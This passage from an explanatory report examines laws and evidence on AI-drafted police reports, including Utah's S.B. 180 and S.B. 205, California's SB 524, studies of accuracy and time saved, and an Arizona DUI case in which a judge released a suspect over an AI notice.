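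The department would have had to review the policy every year and post it on its own website, or on a state website if it had none. It would have had 30 days to correct anything out of date. The posting rule would not have applied to security and management in prisons and jails, and the department would not have had to list the settings of tools such as spell checkers.

If this rule had been in force in 2025, West Jordan's website should have shown whether its police used the error-insertion setting. That would help settle whether the frog could have been a deliberate error. But the bill did not require departments to keep old versions online, so the answer might have disappeared if the settings changed.

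Under the last new clause, a department's failure to comply "does not preclude the use of" the software or of evidence created with it. The clause applied to the whole section, including the notice and the author's certification that S.B. 180 already requires. A defendant could not have had a report excluded just because it lacked them, although a defence lawyer could still have asked the officer why they were missing. S.B. 180 does not specify how a court should treat such a report, so S.B. 205 would have weakened defendants' argument for excluding it.

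### How the bill failed

The bill that Pitcher introduced on 27 January was broader. The Utah Legislature's text of that date covered any AI technology, including camera systems, and required a notice in every report made with one. It exempted spelling and grammar checkers only from the list a department had to publish. Read literally, the bill would have required an AI notice in a report that an officer had only spell-checked with AI.

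On 12 February the Senate's judiciary committee voted 8–0 to recommend a narrower text, according to the Utah State Senate (2026). This version, also published by the Utah Legislature, covered only generative AI and added the exception for prisons and jails. It did not yet contain the clause on evidence.

According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the full Senate passed the bill on 25 February, took it back the same day to replace the text, and passed the new version on 26 February. The site lists 28 senators in favour, none against and one absent. The bill then went to the House, where Representative Matthew Gwynn sponsored it.

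On 6 March, the last day of the session, the House moved the bill onto its calendar for a final vote, sent it back to the Rules Committee, struck its enacting clause and returned it to the Senate. A bill cannot become law without this clause, which reads "Be it enacted by the Legislature of the state of Utah". Utah's legislature routinely strikes it from bills that have not passed by the end of the session. FastDemocracy lists no House vote on the bill itself. The Utah Legislature's *2026 Passed Bills* (2026), a summary of new criminal justice laws, does not include S.B. 205 either, though the summary is not presented as complete.

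The bill's published history gives no reason for its failure. It reached the House eight days before the session ended, and no senator had voted against it, so it may have run out of time. But House members may have objected in private.

There is no evidence that the frog story prompted the bill either. Pitcher introduced the bill less than four weeks after the story began to spread, so she could have heard it, but neither the bill's text nor its published history mentions the frog. The bill has more in common with 2025 news reports that police departments were quietly turning off Draft One's safeguards. The committee hearing would be the most likely place to find a mention of the frog.

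### California requires police to keep the first draft

Unlike both Utah bills, California's SB 524 requires police to keep the original draft. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 524*.

SB 524 requires the notice to use this exact sentence: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." A department can therefore find all such reports with one search. But the notice doesn't show whether software wrote one paragraph or the whole report.

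The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so a version that an officer has edited does not count. EFF supported keeping this draft because it would help lawyers, judges and supervisors see which parts the software had written. In a 2024 memo to the police in King County, Daniel Clark objected that Draft One did not track "how many errors an officer fixed in prior drafts", according to OPB's *Clackamas County District Attorney’s office looks to spend on new AI tools* (2026). With the first drafts on file, a California department could count those corrections, though the law does not require it to.

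An earlier version of the bill would also have required the log of AI use to record who changed the report, as a letter from the California Public Defenders Association shows. The final law does not require this, so comparing the first draft with the final report will show the changes but may not show who made them.

SB 524 applies to software that drafts a report from body or dashboard camera recordings, or that turns an officer's dictation into a narrative. It does not clearly cover an officer who types notes into a chatbot and asks for a report. The law limits how software companies use police data but allows them to look at it to fix problems, reduce bias or improve their systems.

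### The police objections and the replies

The Peace Officer Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed SB 524. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for members of the state Assembly, the association feared that a notice on every page would make reports look unreliable and give defence lawyers something to attack, even if an officer had used AI only to correct grammar.

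Kate Chatfield, who heads the public defenders' association, argued that judges, juries, lawyers and defendants "deserve to know who wrote the police report". Her statement appears in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, an announcement from the office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, the bill's author. Arreguín said that AI hallucinates at significant rates and that a police report can help to decide whether somebody loses their freedom. These are good reasons for a notice, but the police have a point about its wording, which doesn't tell readers how much the software wrote. Readers can learn that from the first draft, but only if they can get a copy.

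The police association also said the definition of AI was broad enough to cover spell checkers and transcription software. The final text largely meets this objection by limiting the law to software that drafts or rewrites the narrative.

Its complaint about the cost of keeping "all drafts" seems to refer to an earlier version of the bill. LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session* reproduces a version that required keeping every draft, but lawmakers later changed it to require only the first. According to the California Legislature's analysis, adopting new policies and checking the software might cost the state's roughly 600 police agencies more than $150,000 in total, a rough minimum of $250 each.

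The public defenders replied that Draft One could already do everything the bill required and that departments would only have to change its settings. They were wrong about the most important requirement, keeping the first draft, which Draft One did not do at the time. Arreguín more carefully listed only the notice, the log and the saving of recordings as features of existing products, leaving out first drafts.

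Under SB 524, a draft does not count as an officer's statement, which removes some of the "disclosure headaches" that had worried Axon. If the software writes that a suspect had a knife and the officer corrects this to a phone, a defence lawyer should not be able to claim that the officer changed their story. The draft could still embarrass the police if it showed that an officer had missed an obvious error.

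The police association's remaining worry was that a paperwork mistake, such as a lost draft, could look like deliberate misconduct. SB 524 has no special protection against this, but it sets no penalty and does not require courts to exclude the report. Utah's S.B. 205 would have protected the use of the evidence, but not an officer from discipline.

### What each rule would have done about the frog

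These rules could only have affected whether somebody caught the mistake, whether outsiders learned of it, and whether a copy survived. None of them would have stopped a microphone from recording a film or a language model from treating the film's dialogue as real.

| Rule | Would it have kept the frog out of a signed report? | Would it have helped outsiders find the error? | Would it have preserved the draft? |
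|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's S.B. 180, in force since May 2025 | Probably, if the officer really read the report before certifying it | Only by showing that AI helped to write the signed report | No |
| Heber City's policy of April 2026 | Training might have helped, if the policy covers the police | Unclear | Unclear |
| Utah's S.B. 205, which failed | Only if publishing the settings had led the department to use stricter ones | It would have shown which safeguards the department used | No, unless the department chose to save drafts |
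| California's SB 524, in force since January 2026 | Probably, if the officer really checked the facts before signing | The log would have led to the recording, for anyone with access to it | Yes, if it was the first draft of an official report |

Of the four, only SB 524 clearly requires police to keep a draft like the one Sever described. With that draft and the recording, an investigator could have learned whether a film was on, which one it was, and whether an officer deleted the frog before signing. If the department used Draft One's new option for saving drafts, the saved text would also show whether the frog came from the model or the error-insertion setting.

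The public might still never have heard about the frog, because California's SB 524 does not require departments to publish their drafts or report the errors in them. It also requires them to keep a draft only if there is an official report. If an officer in West Jordan was only trying out the software on a staged scene, or threw the draft away and wrote the report by hand, the department might not have had to keep the draft even under that law.

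## Tests, errors and a court case elsewhere, 2026

There is no reliable count of the mistakes that report-writing software makes. For most of its history, Draft One kept no copy of what the language model wrote, and EFF concluded that this made it extremely difficult to assess the program's effect on justice over time. The evidence on whether the frog error was unusual or a visible case of a common fault is limited to officers' complaints, small tests and a few experiments.

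### Officers' complaints in Lafayette

On 22 July 2026, Thomas Brewster reported in Forbes on emails between police officers in Lafayette, Indiana, which the magazine had obtained through a public records request. *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (Cushing, 2026) quotes the main passages. The emails are about Form One, a newer Axon product that fills in a report's names, addresses and similar details, while Draft One writes the narrative.

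After seven months of testing, many Lafayette officers thought Form One was wasting their time. It got names and number plates wrong even when somebody had said them clearly on the recording. One officer wrote that a simple form he used to fill in by hand in 30 seconds now took three minutes, because he had so many errors to correct.

Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product. According to Cushing, neither the company nor the police would provide information that might show whether the final version would be better. Axon's reply is partly reasonable, since departments test early versions to find faults. But officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, had saved no measurable time with Draft One, partly because they still had to enter such details by hand. A reliable Form One could have solved that problem, but the version tested in Lafayette made it worse.

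Cushing goes too far in arguing that if Axon's software can't get a name right, there is little reason to trust it with the story of a police stop. Names and number plates are unusually hard for speech recognition because the surrounding words give far fewer clues to them than to the words in an ordinary sentence. The emails are also complaints, which satisfied officers have less reason to write, and the quoted passages give no number of reports or errors. They do show that some mistakes are ordinary. A wrong digit in a number plate looks as normal as the right one, and it could lead the police to the wrong person's home.

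Brewster also spoke to Lt. Matthew Barter, who had helped run the Manchester experiment. Barter told him officers there spent a lot of time removing irrelevant material, correcting inaccuracies and adding facts the program had missed. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," he said.

### A threat that the woman had denied

In October 2026 Australia's ABC News described an error by Draft One itself that was much more serious than the frog. An officer was trying out the program on a past case. As Fradella and White retell it, the draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. The officer checked the body-camera footage and found that the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

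Several faults could produce such a sentence. Speech recognition may have missed the word "no". The officer on the recording may have asked about threats, and the language model may have treated the question as the answer. Someone else, such as a dispatcher on the radio, may have mentioned threats. Without the transcript, no one can tell which of these happened, or whether the error was a hallucination or a misattribution.

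Nothing in the sentence would make a reader suspicious, because a history of threats is a common reason for police to be called about somebody with a gun. Such a history could also affect whether a court releases a suspect or orders him to stay away from his partner. It would be at least as dangerous if a woman reported threats and the draft said there had been none, because the next officer or judge might underestimate the risk to her.

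Recordings of violent arguments are also hard for software. Mustafa and Husain scored AI systems on how many of their reported events were correct and how many of the actual events they found. On British police footage with shouting or crowds, the systems scored only 37.8 to 49.7 out of 100. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a study of possible police uses of AI, warns that accents and crying can make transcription less accurate, and that officers are unlikely to remember a whole conversation well enough to correct the mistakes. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried a tool that transcribed calls and drafted reports, then stopped using it, possibly for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

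The officer in the Australian test caught the error, as the police say officers will. But someone testing a program is looking for mistakes and has time to replay the footage, which may not be true of an officer finishing a report at the end of a shift. The error shows that Draft One can reverse what a witness said, but not how often it does, because it is unclear how many drafts the police tested.

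More Australian police may soon face this problem. In *AI and the police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail*, Sainsbury (2026) puts law enforcement spending on Axon's Tasers, cameras and online storage at $400 million and expects report-writing software to come next.

### New evidence on time

Axon says officers used Draft One to write up 100,000 incidents in the program's first year and saved 2.2 million minutes, or 22 minutes per report. Axon spokesperson Rasleen Krupp told Proof News that the company's figures reflect the experience of many agencies. That is a broader base than one experiment, but without a comparison group, nobody can know how long the same reports would have taken without the program.

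The Manchester experiment had a comparison group. A saving of 22 minutes would have been about 40% of the average report time there, roughly twice the largest saving consistent with the more informative analysis. Other departments may save more time, but Axon has not shown this with a controlled test.

In a British evaluation in 2025, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that a different AI program added 18.5 minutes of work per incident, according to a blog post by the ACLU, which opposes AI-drafted reports. They probably studied the same pilot as the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, in which software wrote witness statements and reports. The AI-written statements were harder to read than the average officer's, and in the first phase some contained hallucinations. A second version was being developed and should do better, so these results may not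 apply to a finished product.

The most favourable independent result on time saved comes from medicine, where similar software turns conversations with patients into notes. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the Manchester experiment, told the ACLU that clinicians who used it saved about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or less than 3%. The clinicians had chosen to take part, so they may have been people the software suited. Adams added that no independent evaluation supports what the companies tell police departments. None of the studies he lists does, but there are very few of them.

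Officers think better of the software. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of one department's patrol officers and supervisors after a randomized trial there. Of the officers who had used the program, 48% said it saved time. But officers assigned to work without it held similar views of its usefulness, speed and effect on quality, with no significant differences, so much of the enthusiasm may have come from what officers expected of AI. The survey was too small to rule out a modest difference.

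Barter has another explanation for why officers feel faster when they are not. "It's a lot less thinking to do," he told Proof News, and he believes this feels like saving time. Less mental effort helps an officer with ten reports to write, but thinking through what happened is how that officer would notice that a draft is wrong.

### New evidence on quality and accuracy

The supervisors in Boehme and colleagues' survey said they noticed better and more complete reports. This is the most favourable finding about quality from outside Axon, but the supervisors were giving their impressions of a trial in their own department and probably knew that some of the reports came from AI.

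Adams and his colleagues then ran a test in which the reviewers did not know which reports officers had written with Draft One. They recruited 92 police supervisors with an average of 21.8 years' experience approving reports, and collected 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomized trial, apparently the one in Manchester. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80.

The reviewers gave the two groups similar marks for overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy. The difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. If there were no true difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 4% of such experiments (p = 0.038).

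This evidence is suggestive but not strong. If the six qualities the reviewers rated were independent and AI affected none of them, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.038 or lower would be 1 − 0.962⁶, or about 21%. The result is more convincing if the researchers chose accuracy as their main measure beforehand.

Adams and his colleagues also found that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six qualities. If each result were an independent coin toss, the chance of all six landing on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. But a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything, so the results are not independent and the true chance is higher. With only 20 AI-assisted reports, a few bad ones could also have had a large effect.

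The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed to the reviewers, who probably had only the text. If so, they could notice a contradiction or a gap, but could not have known that a witness had denied something the report said she claimed. The true difference in accuracy could be larger or smaller than the ratings suggest.

In a computer analysis of the same reports, the AI-assisted ones used longer words and were harder to read. In Axon's own blind test in 2024, experts preferred Draft One's terminology. The two results are compatible, because a report can sound more professional and still be harder for a juror to follow.

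If the reports did come from Manchester, they date from 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so a newer version of Draft One might score better, though it would still have only the audio to work from. The Australian test is more recent, but it is only one example.

Fradella and White, who reviewed the research in December 2026, call the early evidence "unpromising". That is a fair description of the evidence on time savings, but there is too little evidence on accuracy to say whether officers make more mistakes with the software than without it.

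### Whether people catch the errors

Heber City's police chief was counting on supervisors to stop faulty reports. Adams's study is the best available test of how supervisors treat AI-assisted reports, and its results should worry him. The reviewers did no better than chance at telling which reports AI had helped to write. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as expected from a program with no visual input, but approved them just as often.

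The reviewers approved only about 22% of either kind of report, which matches earlier estimates of how many reports pass at the first attempt. But the researchers did not plant false statements in the reports, so the study does not show what share of such errors a supervisor would find.

The police managers marked the AI-assisted reports down for accuracy, but this did not change how many they approved. These results only partly support the ACLU's more hopeful conclusion that polished AI writing does not fool experienced police managers.

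An officer who was at the scene is more likely to catch a mistake, unless the draft changes what he or she remembers. Ferguson, the Utah defence lawyer, raised this worry during Heber City's trial. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, the psychologists Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the researchers tested how an AI-generated report affected participants' memory and view of the incident.

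The same team presented its findings at a conference in Barcelona in May 2026. In *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) reported that errors in an AI-generated police report can distort people's memory of the incident. The two safeguards they tested, one of which was having people actively review the report, gave only partial protection.

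An officer who attended a violent incident may remember it better than someone who read a summary, having seen the room and spoken to the people in it. But an officer who attends several similar calls in one shift may mix them up, and has good reason to trust the recording the software works from. The experiment makes Ferguson's worry more plausible without showing how large the effect is in police work. It also shows a weakness in rules that rely on the officer's review, because if a draft has already changed what the officer remembers, comparing the draft with memory will not reveal the error.

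The defendant and the defence lawyer are the last people who could catch a mistake. Mustafa and Husain write that to challenge a statement made by AI, the defence would have to know that software had produced it, which part of the footage it came from, which version of the model the police had used, and how often that model makes mistakes in similar conditions. The police hold the footage and the logs, and the defence sees them only if the prosecution hands them over.

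### An illustration: how many errors would officers sign?

The following numbers are invented, except for the 100,000 reports, which is the figure Axon gave for Draft One's first year. Suppose that 2% of the drafts contain one serious factual error each, and that officers catch 90% of these errors before signing. The number of errors that remain is

reports × error rate × (1 − share caught) = 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 200.

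The result depends heavily on two rates that nobody has measured in ordinary police work.

| Drafts with a serious error | Signed errors if officers catch 70% | If they catch 90% | If they catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| 2% | 600 | 200 | 20 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

A small department might hardly notice these errors. Suppose it wrote 2,000 reports a year at the same rates, with serious errors in 2% of drafts and officers catching 90% of them. Its officers would still sign about four reports with serious errors each year, and most of those cases would probably end in a guilty plea before anyone replayed the footage.

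The errors that officers sign would also differ from the ones they catch. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 faulty drafts contain something absurd, like an officer turning into a frog, and the other 1,900 something believable. If officers catch every absurd error and 90% of the believable ones, they will sign 190 faulty drafts, all with believable errors. The stories officers tell each other and reporters would come mostly from the 100 absurd drafts. The frog could therefore be an unusual example of either a common problem or a rare one.

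Officers also make mistakes when they write reports without AI. To find out whether the software makes signed reports less accurate, researchers would have to check reports written with and without it against the recordings. None of the studies described here did that.

### The drink-driving case in Arizona

A state trooper in Phoenix arrested a 37-year-old man on Interstate 10 at 12:33 a.m. on 29 October 2026. According to the arrest report, the man was driving at least 100 miles per hour and failing to stay in his lane. The trooper reported smelling alcohol on the man's breath, finding open containers in the car, and seeing "six out of six" signs of intoxication in the roadside tests.

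The report ended with a notice that the trooper had written it "with assistance from Truleo AI", a program from a company that sells software to police. According to Henderson (2026), *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, the notice also said that the content reflected the officer's own observations and that all the facts came "solely" from the officer's account.

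At the man's first hearing, Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court ordered his release. Most reports call Fenzel a judge, but Henderson calls him a commissioner, a court officer who handles such hearings. Fenzel had to decide whether there was probable cause, or reasonable grounds to believe the man had committed a crime. He said he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, in whole or in part, and so could not determine probable cause "at this time". He also expressed doubts in writing about the officer's signature.

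The notice was meant to answer his question by attributing every fact to the officer. But it was part of the same document, and Fenzel had no way to check it. It also left unclear which words the trooper had written and whether anybody had compared them with the recording.

Raul Garcia, who represents the Arizona Department of Public Safety, told Lund that department policy requires troopers to check a draft against the body-camera footage and other evidence, and to verify times, names, locations and actions, before submitting a report. A supervisor must then review it. This rule is stricter than Utah's, which does not define a review. It is unknown whether the trooper followed the policy, because Garcia only described it and a department spokesman declined to discuss the case.

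Fenzel's decision is open to criticism. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, and an officer who signs a statement takes responsibility for it, whoever drafted it. Officers have long reused standard passages, and courts have still read their reports. But Fenzel had to decide from the paperwork and could not question the software. If he doubted that the trooper had made the observations, the detail in the report could not reassure him, because a language model can also produce convincing detail.

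Hatchett (2026) covered the order on 12 November for ABC15, a Phoenix television station, in *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*. The man was due in court that day but did not appear. Henderson calls the hearing a trial, but Lund calls it an arraignment, at which a defendant hears the charges and enters a plea. Lund is more likely to be right, since a trial two weeks after an arrest would be unusually quick.

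Fenzel said that the prosecution could still go forward after his order, and the trooper could presumably support it with a new statement, the footage or testimony. He did not find that anything in the report was false, or rule that courts must reject AI-assisted reports. His order does not bind other judges, and it is unclear from the published accounts what kind of notice or proof would have satisfied him.

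The case also does little to explain how a film could get into a report. If the notice was accurate, Truleo worked from the trooper's account, perhaps dictated, so a background television would affect it much less than it affects software that transcribes a whole encounter.

The notice itself led to the release, which is uncomfortable for police departments. California's police association had warned that such notices would make reports look unreliable, and in this case one did. A department that is free to leave the notice out might conclude that doing so is safer. Police in Utah must include it under S.B. 180. The law also requires a certification, which would give a judge a specific promise from a named officer. But a judge with Fenzel's doubts might still ask which words were the officer's own, and the police might not have kept the draft that could show this.
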